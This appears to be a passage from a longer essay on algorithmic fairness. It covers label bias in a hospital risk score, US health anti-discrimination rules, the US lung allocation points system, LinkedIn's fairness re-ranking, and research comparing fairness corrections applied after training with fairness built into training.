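Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix label bias without new statistical techniques if they invest in better labels. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the Obermeyer paper in a university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, beside an essay by Kusner and Loftus, who argue for also modelling causes. Kusner and Loftus write that if nobody has measured access to care, developers need to work out how it could affect costs before they use costs to estimate need.

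### When records of illness are also biased

A count of diagnoses reflects a patient's need for care better than a medical bill does, but a diagnosis depends on the patient seeing a doctor. In the 2019 study, Black patients had more active illnesses than White patients (1.90 on average against 1.20) but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94). If some of their illnesses went unrecorded, a model trained on diagnoses would still rank them too low.

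*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) measures this problem by comparing models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. Each model chose which 10% of people without a recorded diagnosis should have a test. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, while the one trained on measurements found 89%. The share found among white participants was the same for both models.

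The second model found more cases mainly because it selected 74% of the non-white participants for tests, compared with 26% for the first model. Testing the same numbers of them at random would have found about 74% and 26% of the cases in that group, so neither model was much better than chance at identifying which non-white participants had diabetes. About 3% of those selected had it under either model. The better label improved screening by moving tests to a group in which undiagnosed diabetes was nearly four times as common (2.6% against 0.7%), but it did little to make each test within that group more likely to find a case.

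Laboratory labels can also be biased, because a hospital normally has results only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. To get unbiased labels, it would have to test people who seem healthy too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops statistical methods for cases in which the outcome is known for only some people. One of its examples treats next year's illness and next year's cost as two parts of a single outcome.

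Other recent work tries to detect a bad label before a hospital uses the model. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure, because such a check does not test whether cost is an acceptable substitute for need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* introduces AEquity, a method that compares how well a model can learn each candidate label for different groups. Its developers applied it to the three targets from the 2019 study, using data on only 1,024 patients, and report that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased target. AEquity can choose only among labels that have already been collected.

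If no better label is available, developers can still change the inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the care management example and finds that the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. For example, including distance to a specialist could improve a forecast of cost but make the score worse at ranking patients by illness, because people who live far away may get less care for the same disease.

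### Need and benefit

Even a perfect forecast of illness would not determine who should get a place in the programmes. They are meant for the patients who will benefit most, and these may not be the patients with the greatest needs, although health systems assume they are. For example, extra nursing may prevent a crisis for someone with two unstable conditions but do little for someone with five stable ones.

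A hospital could estimate how much a program helps by offering places at random to some eligible patients and comparing their outcomes with those of the others. It would then have to decide which benefits count, such as fewer emergency visits, longer life or lower costs. It might also prefer to help the sickest patients even when others would gain more. The hospital can choose a label that reflects any of these priorities, but it cannot determine from medical records which one is right.

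### US rules on patient care decision tools

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that the algorithm broke no regulator's rule, which is doubtful. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and federal regulations under it at the time also prohibited methods of administration with a discriminatory effect. But no rule specifically required hospitals to check their prediction tools.

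The government later added a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. They had to comply by 1 May 2025.

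Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a law firm's summary, explains that the rule covers both software and paper flowcharts, but only if they are used for clinical decisions that affect patient care. These include decisions about who is eligible for certain care, so the rule would probably cover the 2019 score. The score did not use race, but it used age and sex, so a hospital would still have to identify the score. A hospital that then checked only the effects of those two inputs could easily overlook the cost target, which caused the racial disparity.

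The rule is still in force, but its future enforcement is uncertain. Before the compliance date, the American College of Radiology reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had removed several online compliance resources, which made its intentions less clear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on race, age, disability and the other remaining grounds.

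In July 2026, however, HHS ended disparate impact liability under its Title VI regulations, though it will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. Intent would be hard to prove for a score like the one from 2019, whose developer excluded race and chose the same target as the rest of the industry. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 bans racial discrimination by reference to Title VI, so hospitals may argue that it, too, now covers only intentional racial discrimination. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, which criticizes a similar change to the Justice Department's rules, argues that Title VI isn't limited to intentional acts, since the statute simply prohibits "discrimination".

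Hospitals will also lose a source of information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including the tool's intended use, the data it learned from and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). A rule finalized in October 2026 removes this requirement, often called the AI "model card". Most of the rule's changes take effect 60 days after publication, in late December, and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to its text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The wider package is meant to reduce the burden on developers and save $1.5 billion, Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

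Disclosure alone would probably not have exposed the problem in 2019. The cost target was already public, and the Society of Actuaries had published a comparison of how well ten such tools, including this one, predicted cost. Someone still had to compare the scores with patients' actual health, separately for each racial group. A hospital can do that with its own records, but without the model card it may first have to ask the vendor what the score predicts.

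## The points system for allocating donor lungs

The hospital score's developer decided what counted as need by choosing a training label. For donor lungs in the United States, officials publish this kind of decision as a table of points. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national allocation rules, introduced the lung composite allocation score on 9 March 2023.

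When a donor's lungs become available, software removes patients who cannot use them, such as those with an incompatible blood type, and sorts the rest by score. A local organ procurement organization then offers the lungs in that order. The previous system first sorted patients into groups, such as those who shared the donor's blood type and were within 250 nautical miles, and used a medical score only within each group. A very ill patient just beyond that distance could therefore rank below a much healthier one within it.

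### Survival forecasts and added points

Two statistical models supply the medical part of the score. One predicts how many of the next 365 days a patient would live without a transplant, and the other predicts how many of the first 1,826 days (five years) after a transplant the patient would live. Both start from a baseline survival curve and adjust it for facts such as age, diagnosis and walking distance. Neither uses blood type or the distance to the donor.

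The current weights come from OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, and the original ones from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| Attribute | Maximum points, March 2023 | Maximum points since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
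| Antibodies against donor tissue | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Previous living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance) | 10 | 15 |

A curve converts each attribute into a rating from 0 to 100%, and the score multiplies the rating by the weight. For urgency, the formula is

points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24

The curve is steepest for the sickest patients, so losing ten days of expected survival adds more points at 50 days than at 300. The curve can also be used to compare the other priorities with urgency. A child's 18.89 points equal the urgency points of an adult expected to live about 24 days of the next year. A previous living donor's 4.72 points equal those of an adult expected to live about 166 days. More accurate survival forecasts could not show whether either priority is weighted correctly against urgency.

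### Two patients under three versions of the score

Suppose lungs from a type O donor become available, and two adults of the same height and diagnosis could use them. Ruth has blood type O, is listed 800 nautical miles away and is expected to live 275 days of the next year without a transplant. Carl has type A, is listed 100 miles away and is expected to live 300 days. Both are forecast to live 1,430 days after a transplant. Neither has antibodies or has donated an organ. The table leaves out their height points, which are identical.

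| Current points | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1.19 | 0.76 |
| Survival after a transplant | 18.49 | 18.49 |
| Blood type | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Distance | 6.75 | 13.20 |
| Total | 31.15 | 32.74 |

Ruth's case is more urgent and she is harder to match, but Carl gets the first offer because he is closer. The order would have been different in late 2023.

| Rules in force from | Ruth | Carl | First offer |
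|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 28.98 | 29.27 | Carl |
| September 2023 | 33.53 | 29.53 | Ruth |
| May 2026 | 31.15 | 32.74 | Carl |

The lead changes twice although the forecasts stay the same, and the published weights explain only part of this. Blood type had a weight of 5 in both 2023 versions, but the first version's curve gave type O patients only 9.1% of those points. In 2026 the weight on distance rose by half, but Carl's advantage for distance rose from 1.15 points to 6.45. This was mainly because the new curve drops steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. Ruth would have stayed ahead with the higher weight and the old curves.

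### How OPTN chose the weights

OPTN could begin with the priorities implied by its old rules. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) applied a statistical model of choice to past rankings to estimate how much each factor had counted. They found that proximity had counted most. This method can recover a policy's past priorities but cannot show whether they were right.

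According to Valapour, a lung specialist at the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), several rounds of such analysis led to a score that gave 15% of its weight to patients' biology and 20% to patient access, the category that covers children and previous donors. The final score gave patient access 25%. OPTN also ran a survey that asked people to compare the competing priorities.

SRTR then simulated scenarios in which distance made up 10, 15 or 20% of the score and urgency counted either as much as survival after a transplant or twice as much. OPTN's lung committee, which includes transplant doctors and patient representatives, chose 10% for distance and equal weights for urgency and survival. Public comment opened on 3 August 2021, according to OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, and the proposal went to the Board in December.

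### The blood type correction

Type O patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors. Patients with any other blood type can accept type O lungs as well as lungs of their own type. The old system protected type O patients by generally offering lungs first to people with the donor's blood type. The new score replaced this protection with points, and its first version gave type O patients 0.455 points and type A patients 0.0455.

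*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) compares the three months before and after the change. Transplants for type O patients fell from 308 to 276, and their share of all transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, although type O patients remained about half of the waiting list. The percentages imply that transplants for patients with other blood types rose from about 364 to 504. The share of type O donor lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

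The committee had considered giving blood type more weight in 2021. It decided against this because SRTR's simulation predicted that type O patients would get more transplants under every scenario, so extra points might have been unfair to other patients. After the fall in transplants, SRTR staff found that the simulation had left out the compatibility filter, which makes type O patients hard to match, and had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Without the filter, the simulation could not show that the score's points and the filter could produce a bad result together even if each worked as designed.

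The committee found the problem because its monitoring plan included transplants by blood type. It proposed a new curve that gave type O patients the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. This time, a team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a corrected simulation of the proposal, and SRTR re-sorted actual lists from March to July 2023 under the new points. Both analyses suggested that type O patients would be less ill by the time they received a transplant. The Board approved the change on 22 September after a two-week comment period (OPTN, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, 2023), and it took effect five days later.

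### Deaths, transplants and distance since 2023

In the first year after the change, transplants rose from 281 to 327 for every 100 years that patients together spent on the waiting list, and removals because patients died or became too sick fell from 24 to 17, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous*. These official results compare periods before and after the change, without a control group.

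The score probably explains only part of the improvement, because the supply of donor lungs also grew. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, records 3,375 adult transplants in 2024, 326 more than the year before. Adult deaths before transplant fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 but rose to 16.2 in 2024. Valapour and colleagues suggest that the rise may be temporary. When the sickest patients receive transplants quickly, the remaining list is healthier for a while, and its death rate then returns towards normal. Among the sickest group, deaths per 100 patient-years fell from 214.3 in 2015 to 135.8 in 2024, though much of that decline could have happened before the score was introduced.

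The share of transplants in which the lungs traveled at least 500 miles also rose, from less than 15% to more than half.

The correction reduced the disadvantage that the score had worsened for type O patients, but did not remove it. In October 2025 the committee compared the two years after the correction with the two years before the score existed. It found a statistically significant fall in the death rate for type O patients and a higher transplant rate for every blood type, but the gap between type O and the rest had widened (OPTN, 2025). In 2024 type O patients received 271.4 transplants per 100 patient-years, compared with 907.9 for type AB.

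The height curve gives large bonuses to very short patients, and since 2023 adults under 150 cm have had a higher transplant rate than those between 150 and 160 cm. Patients in the 150 to 160 cm group had the highest death rate of any height group in 2024, at 19.1. Valapour and colleagues think these patients may have similar trouble finding lungs that fit but get too few points for it.

The score doesn't account for how blood type and height combine. If a patient's height rules out 80% of donors and she also has type O blood, she can use lungs from only 10% of donors, assuming the two traits are independent. Yet she gets the same 4.72 points for type O as a patient whose height rules out almost no donors. In April 2025 the committee discussed a replacement that would give up to 10 points for height and blood type together, based on a patient's projected access to compatible donors (OPTN,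 2025).

### Why the Board put more weight on distance

The score determines who receives a lung only when people follow its ranking. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs rose when the score was introduced. About 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. Out-of-sequence allocation weakened the blood type correction. Type O patients received 87% of type O donors' lungs allocated in sequence, but 78% of those allocated out of sequence.

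HRSA thought the longer distances had made the list too hard to work through. The committee's minutes from October 30 (OPTN, 2025) show that the median number of transplant programs among the first 25 places on the list had risen from about 8 to 15. Hospitals have 30 minutes to reply to each offer after the first, so reaching the twentieth patient can take more than 11 hours. But most out-of-sequence offers happened near the top of the list, before an organization would have contacted many hospitals. HRSA replied that organizations facing a complicated list may go straight to hospitals they expect to accept.

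The committee had wanted to give type O patients more priority, but the Board told it to deal with compliance first and consider a higher weight on distance. In simulations, a 15% weight with the new curve shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of programs in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. That would reverse only about a quarter of the increase since 2023. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the simulation's margin of error.

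On 17 November the committee voted 12 to 0 to keep the existing weights while it monitored the problem, according to minutes from OPTN (2025). When asked for a fallback, nine members chose the 15% version and three abstained. Three days later the Board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the fallback as an emergency measure (OPTN, 2025). The change took effect on 7 May 2026.

### Objections to the 2026 weights

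Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient organization, objected in a letter that 17 other groups supported. It argued that the Board had overridden its own experts without first asking the public, and that the change took points from patients who were already difficult to match. It also said that the problem of out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself. The Board's meeting summary partly supports this last point, as it describes a sharp decline towards pre-2023 levels.

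HRSA answered that skipping people on the list is itself unfair. It estimated that the practice had affected about 90% of waiting patients across all organs. It also called the predicted increase in deaths partly speculative, because the increase was small and the simulation used data from 2024, when about 15% of lungs went out of sequence. Some Board members doubted that the recent improvement would last once scrutiny eased.

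I think the case for some action is stronger than the case for an emergency. The simulated rise in deaths is within the margin of error, so it shows neither that more patients will die nor that the change is safe. HRSA expected useful data after about two months and said that OPTN could then adjust the policy. An SRTR representative warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to reveal harm so quickly, and that patients may become much sicker before transplant without affecting the death rate. SRTR also told the committee that the new weights could even increase out-of-sequence offers if hospitals tried to compensate type O and short patients for their reduced access.

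The timing also makes the policy harder to evaluate. If out-of-sequence offers keep falling, people may credit the new weights for a decline that began before them. OPTN's monitoring plan reduces this risk by treating August 2025 to May 2026, when awareness of the problem had increased, as a separate comparison period. It also breaks down results by blood type, height and age. Public reporting has been slower. In June, HRSA was still developing dashboards showing out-of-sequence offers for each organ, according to a summary of that month's Board meeting (OPTN, 2026).

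The Board put the weights into effect without waiting for public comment, and the comment period closed eight weeks later, on 3 July 2026. The Board does not appear to have decided by early December whether to keep the weights. Under the emergency resolution, they expire in May 2027 unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces them.

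## Adding a fairness rule after training compared with building it in

OPTN adds points to survival forecasts without changing the forecasting models. A company that trains its own ranking model can also build a fairness goal into the training, and researchers have compared the two approaches in proofs and experiments. LinkedIn chose to add its fairness rule after training and published the rule and its reasons.

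### LinkedIn's re-ranking rule

LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search hundreds of millions of members by criteria such as skills and job titles. Models score the members who match a search by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search*, describe how the company re-ranked these results by gender. The target share for women is their share of everyone who matches the search. If a group's target share is *p*, the rule for the first *k* places is

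⌊pk⌋ ≤ members of the group ≤ ⌈pk⌉

where the brackets mean rounding down on the left and up on the right. The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm picks that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it picks the best remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

If women make up 40% of the matching candidates, there must be at least one woman in the top 3, two in the top 5, three in the top 8 and four in the top 10. The scores in the table are invented.

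| Place | By score alone | Women required so far | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | 0 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | 0 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.90 | 1 | Woman, 0.86 |
| 4 | Man, 0.88 | 1 | Man, 0.90 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.86 | 2 | Woman, 0.80 |
| 6 | Man, 0.84 | 2 | Man, 0.88 |
| 7 | Man, 0.82 | 2 | Man, 0.84 |
| 8 | Woman, 0.80 | 3 | Woman, 0.74 |
| 9 | Man, 0.78 | 3 | Man, 0.82 |
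| 10 | Man, 0.76 | 4 | Woman, 0.70 |

The women in places 11 and 12 replace the men who scored 0.78 and 0.76, and the average score of the top ten falls from 0.852 to 0.842. If women had the highest scores, the same rule would move men up.

The rule takes the recruiter's search as given, so if a recruiter asks for a job title that few women hold, the top of the list will contain few women. Geyik and colleagues relate their target to equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection in every group. Their target meets this definition only if everyone who matches the search counts as qualified.

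LinkedIn had practical reasons to put the rule last. The rule works with any model, so engineers can replace the model without redesigning the rule. Other rules, such as one that removes people who already work at the recruiter's company, also change the list after scoring and could undo a balance that training had achieved. LinkedIn re-ranks twice, because its first model passes only its top candidates to a second one. Geyik and colleagues regard fairness in training as a possible complement and their own rule as a "fail-safe".

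The algorithm always meets its minimums with two or three groups if each group has enough candidates, but it can fail with four. Suppose two groups have targets of 40% and two have targets of 10%. If candidates from the two 10% groups take the first two places, both 40% groups need a member by place 3, but only one place is left. This could happen if LinkedIn defined groups by both gender and age. The paper offers another algorithm that always meets the minimums, but its lists had lower scores in simulations.

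### What the live test measured

In 2018 LinkedIn ran a three-week test with hundreds of thousands of recruiters and gave a random half of them re-ranked results. The share of searches in which every gender met its minimum throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 places, the less well represented gender typically went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted changed by about 1% or less, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the rule to all Recruiter users.

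The gain in representation mostly confirms that the software worked, since the rule enforces those minimums directly. The message counts are more informative because they suggest recruiters lost little. Geyik and colleagues do not report how many messages went to women or whom recruiters hired, so the test can't show how much women gained from being more visible.

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2021) examined whether making under-represented candidates more visible gets them selected more often. Participants in a hiring simulation chose among candidates from TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, in lists of three women and seven men. The researchers sorted the lists by TaskRabbit's own ranking, by LinkedIn's fair-ranking algorithm or at random. Fair ranking generally increased the selection of under-represented candidates, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the job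 and the candidates' profiles, and an employer who prefers men for a job can still pass over a woman ranked third.

### What an outside audit found

LinkedIn has not shown publicly that the 2018 rule is still in use. For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected results for about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025. In nearly every search for a specific position, women held a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the full list. After about place 75, the gap was close to zero.

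The published rule would leave women less than one place short at any point in the list. The auditors found a larger shortfall near the top, even after allowing for the fact that a short list cannot match every percentage exactly. LinkedIn may have changed the rule, or the auditors may have seen a different list from the one it applies to. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper product that hides the details of people outside the user's extended network. They also inferred gender from first names, and these inferences matched their manual labels 95% of the time.

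Behzad and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn probably still uses some demographic correction. This is weak evidence, because the makeup of any ranking gets closer to that of the whole pool as it includes more candidates. Six of the eight searches with the most complete data returned fewer than 200 people, so the first 75 places in those six covered between 45% and 68% of the candidates.

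The audit also found a problem that a fairness rule applied to each list separately does not address. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 places more often than men, by about seven percentage points. A recruiter could see a balanced list every day while individual women appeared on fewer days than individual men.

### Correcting a finished score by group

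*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to correct a yes-or-no decision without retraining the model. The method uses only a person's score and group. For equal opportunity, a lender sets a cut-off for each group so that it approves the same share of people who would repay in every group. A stricter definition, equalized odds, also requires the same approval rate among people who would default. Meeting both conditions can require the lender to decide some cases at random.

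Hardt and colleagues compared several definitions of fairness on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the FICO scale and data on race and default. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on a borrower with an 18% chance of default.

| Rule for the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each race | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
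| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Same approval rate for each race | 69.8% |

All five rules use the same finished score, so the differences in profit come entirely from the choice of rule. An American lender could not legally use the race-specific cut-offs.

The paper also proves that this kind of correction can be optimal when the score is the most accurate forecast possible from the available information, including group membership. In that case, no other method, including training a new model with fairness built in, can meet the same fairness definition with a lower expected loss. If the score is close to the best forecast, the corrected decisions are close to optimal too. The result covers fairness definitions that depend only on the decision, the outcome and the group.

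Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion about pretrial detention in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let *c* be the harm of detaining someone, on a scale where the benefit of preventing one such crime is 1. Without a fairness constraint, a court's best policy is to detain everyone whose *p* is above *c*.

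Now suppose that the court must detain the same share of harmless defendants in each group. Each detention has an expected benefit of *p* − *c* and adds 1 − *p* to the expected number of harmless people detained. The constraint works like a price λ on those mistakes, with a different λ for each group. Detention is worthwhile when

p − c − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > (c + λ) / (1 + λ)

The best rule is therefore still a cut-off on risk, but each group has its own. If *c* is 0.30, a penalty of 0.10 gives a cut-off of about 36%, and a penalty of −0.10 gives one of about 22%. A negative penalty means the court must detain more people from that group to equalize the rates. With these cut-offs, the court would release a defendant with a 30% risk from the first group and detain one with the same risk from the second.

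The proof assumes accurate risk estimates, a smooth spread of risk, the same harms and benefits for everyone, and permission to use group membership. Using data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that equalizing detention rates across groups would raise violent crime by 9% compared with a single cut-off, and that equalizing the rates only among harmless defendants would raise it by 7%. Building the constraint into training could not avoid this increase, because group-specific cut-offs are already the best way to meet the constraint.

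### When correction afterwards does worse

These results depend on the score keeping all the useful information. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting a model after training can work very badly when the model is more limited.

In one example, a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay, which half of them will, and may use only one of two inputs. One input is group membership, which matches the outcome for 99% of applicants. The other is a test that is right for 98% of applicants, with the same error rates in both groups. Ordinary training produces a model that uses group membership because that gives fewer errors. A correction for equalized odds after training then can't distinguish between applicants in the same group, since they all have the same score. It can only treat both groups identically, which gives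 an error rate of 50%. Training with the constraint would produce a model that uses the test and is wrong for only 2% of applicants.

A model that used both inputs would have avoided the problem. The example therefore counts against correcting a model that has already discarded useful information, which is more likely to happen when the model is simple or has little training data. Woodworth and colleagues also showed that training under an exact equalized odds constraint can be computationally intractable. They proposed combining the two approaches: train with an approximate constraint on half of the data, then correct the result using the other half.

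### The 11,000-model benchmark

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Cruz and Hardt tested how much this matters in practice. They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, each with about 49,000 to 3.2 million records. Five datasets used American census data to predict outcomes such as income and employment, and the sixth was a survey of medical spending. Some models had fairness built into their training or input data, while others were ordinary models.

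Cruz and Hardt then took the most accurate ordinary model and gave it group-specific cut-offs. The adjusted model was at least as accurate as the other methods at every level of fairness.

Many earlier papers had reported the opposite, but Cruz and Hardt identified two errors in how those papers compared methods. One was comparing methods that used different underlying models. If a built-in fairness method uses a powerful model and the added rule uses a simple one, the built-in method may look better only because of its model. To remove this advantage, Cruz and Hardt reversed the fairness training as far as possible by giving each model the group cut-offs that maximized its accuracy, a step they call "unprocessing".

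The other error was to compare methods that achieved different amounts of fairness. Suppose the original gap in error rates is 20 percentage points. A training method that cuts the gap to 10 will often keep more accuracy than a correction applied after training that cuts it to zero, but the correction could also be set to leave a gap of 10.

The benchmark is consistent with both Hardt and colleagues and Woodworth and colleagues. Hardt and colleagues proved that correcting a model after training is optimal when its forecast is close to the best possible, and flexible models trained on large tables of data can come that close. The example in Woodworth and colleagues needs a restricted model.

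Cruz and Hardt's study was large, but its scope was narrow. They tested only yes-or-no predictions on tabular data, using equal error rates as the measure of fairness, and they had group membership available for every decision. They could include only methods that were feasible to run. None of their tests involved a ranked list, where a candidate's position matters as well as whether the candidate is selected.

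### Rankings that separate scores cannot produce

*Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) gives another reason to apply a fairness rule to rankings after the items are scored. It proves that when a model scores each item separately, sorting by those scores cannot always reach the best trade-off between relevance and fairness, even if fairness is part of the training goal and data is unlimited.

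For example, two equally relevant candidates from group A and one from group B might compete for three places. The places receive attention worth 1, 0.63 and 0.50, and the aim is to give both groups the same average attention.

| Order | Average for A | Average for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| A, B, A | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| B, A, A | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The fairest order puts B between the two As. But the As have the same relevance and group, so a model given only those facts gives them the same score, and sorting places them next to each other. Adding random noise to the scores would only sometimes produce the fairest order.

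The paper's proof relies on the same difficulty. The best position for a B candidate changes with the number of As, so a score fixed in advance must be wrong for some lists.

Singh and colleagues then compared methods on artificial lists of eight items, where they could check every possible order. A greedy re-ranker similar to LinkedIn's came close to the best trade-offs when relevance mattered more than fairness. When fairness mattered more, its early choices left it with poor options later. Beam search, which keeps several partial lists and drops the worst at each step, did better even with only four lists. Both re-rankers beat learned scores. On criminal-risk data, where the re-rankers had to estimate relevance, they again did at least as well as the learned scores over most of the range.

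The proof applies only to models that score each item separately. A model that takes the whole list as input could learn to place B in the middle. The proof also assumes two groups and a fairness measure based on the attention each group receives. Singh and colleagues accept that learned scores may be enough when the goal is fairness in the scores themselves.

### Learned corrections and fairness in the top K

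Some methods train the fairness rule but leave the main model unchanged, as Meta did with its bid multiplier. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a small network that adds a learned correction to each score from a frozen recommender. They train it to spread attention more evenly among providers, such as brands, while keeping relevant items near the top. If the target changes, an operator retrains only the small network.

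The table compares it with SDRO, which builds fairness into training, and CPFair, which re-ranks finished lists. Accuracy is a standard measure of how high relevant items rank. Inequality is the Gini index, which is zero when all providers get equal attention.

| Method | Beauty products: accuracy loss, inequality | Films and TV: accuracy loss, inequality | Beer: accuracy loss, inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
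| Original recommender | –, 0.73 | –, 0.77 | –, 0.94 |
| SDRO (in training) | 6.5%, 0.63 | 12.5%, 0.66 | 16.2%, 0.86 |
| CPFair (re-ranking) | 6.8%, 0.64 | 17.0%, 0.65 | 21.1%, 0.87 |
| Learned correction | 5.7%, 0.63 | 6.2%, 0.64 | 13.5%, 0.85 |

The learned correction did best on both measures, although its loss of 6 to 13% is larger than the "negligible" loss Li, Cheng and colleagues report. Of the other two methods, SDRO kept more accuracy, while CPFair had lower inequality for films and TV.

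The result also depends on how fairness is measured. The coefficient of variation reacts more strongly to a few very prominent providers. On this measure, the learned correction made attention to beauty brands less equal, raising the coefficient from 2.07 to 2.25, while CPFair made it more equal, lowering the coefficient to 1.56. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals on all three of its datasets as the emphasis shifts from neglected providers to dominant ones. An operator therefore has to decide which inequality matters before judging which method is fairer.

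Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for building fairness in, in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*. Their training loss penalizes the squared difference between two groups' average attention, counting only items in the first *K* places. This suits cases where a decision-maker considers only those items, such as an employer who interviews only the top candidates. Because items enter and leave the top *K* abruptly as scores change, they replace the cut-off with a smooth approximation that training can adjust gradually.

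The method generally gave more accurate rankings than other training methods at the same level of fairness, in tests on MovieLens and Netflix film ratings with *K* between 50 and 200. The groups were kinds of film, such as horror films and all others, so the tests give little evidence of how the method would treat people.

Zhang and colleagues argue that re-ranking gives worse trade-offs because the model learns without the fairness constraint. They say training with the constraint guarantees that fairness cannot improve further without a loss of relevance. Their experiments don't compare the two approaches, because all the competing methods also work during training. The guarantee is stronger than their convergence proof supports, since the proof shows only that training reaches a point where small changes no longer help. Singh and colleagues also show that even the best possible set of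 separate scores may not produce the best ranking.

Their stronger argument is that re-ranking by group requires knowing each candidate's group whenever the system produces a list, while a model trained for fairness needs group labels only during training.

### When a rule added afterwards fails

Group labels are often missing. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have reported their race, according to Behzad and colleagues. LinkedIn estimates race for fairness measurements, but it encrypts and combines the estimates, then discards them, so it could not use them to re-rank a list. Where labels exist, the law may forbid their use, as it does for group-specific credit scores. Building fairness into training avoids looking up a person's group at the moment of decision, though it leaves some legal questions open.

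A re-ranker is also limited to the candidates it receives. If only five of 100 candidates are women, no order can put eight women in the first 20 places. An operator can ask for a longer list, but that takes more computation. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest correcting the training data as well. They replace each rating with its percentile among the ratings for the same item, which reduces the advantage that popular items get from their many high ratings. Re-ranking then achieved similar fairness with much shorter candidate lists.

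Even when every candidate reaches the re-ranker, a small pool can run out of candidates from one group. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) point out in *hyperFA\*IR* that this eventually happens when the target exceeds the group's share of the pool. If the target is 50% and 30 of 100 candidates are women, the last woman appears by place 60, and men fill the remaining 40 places.

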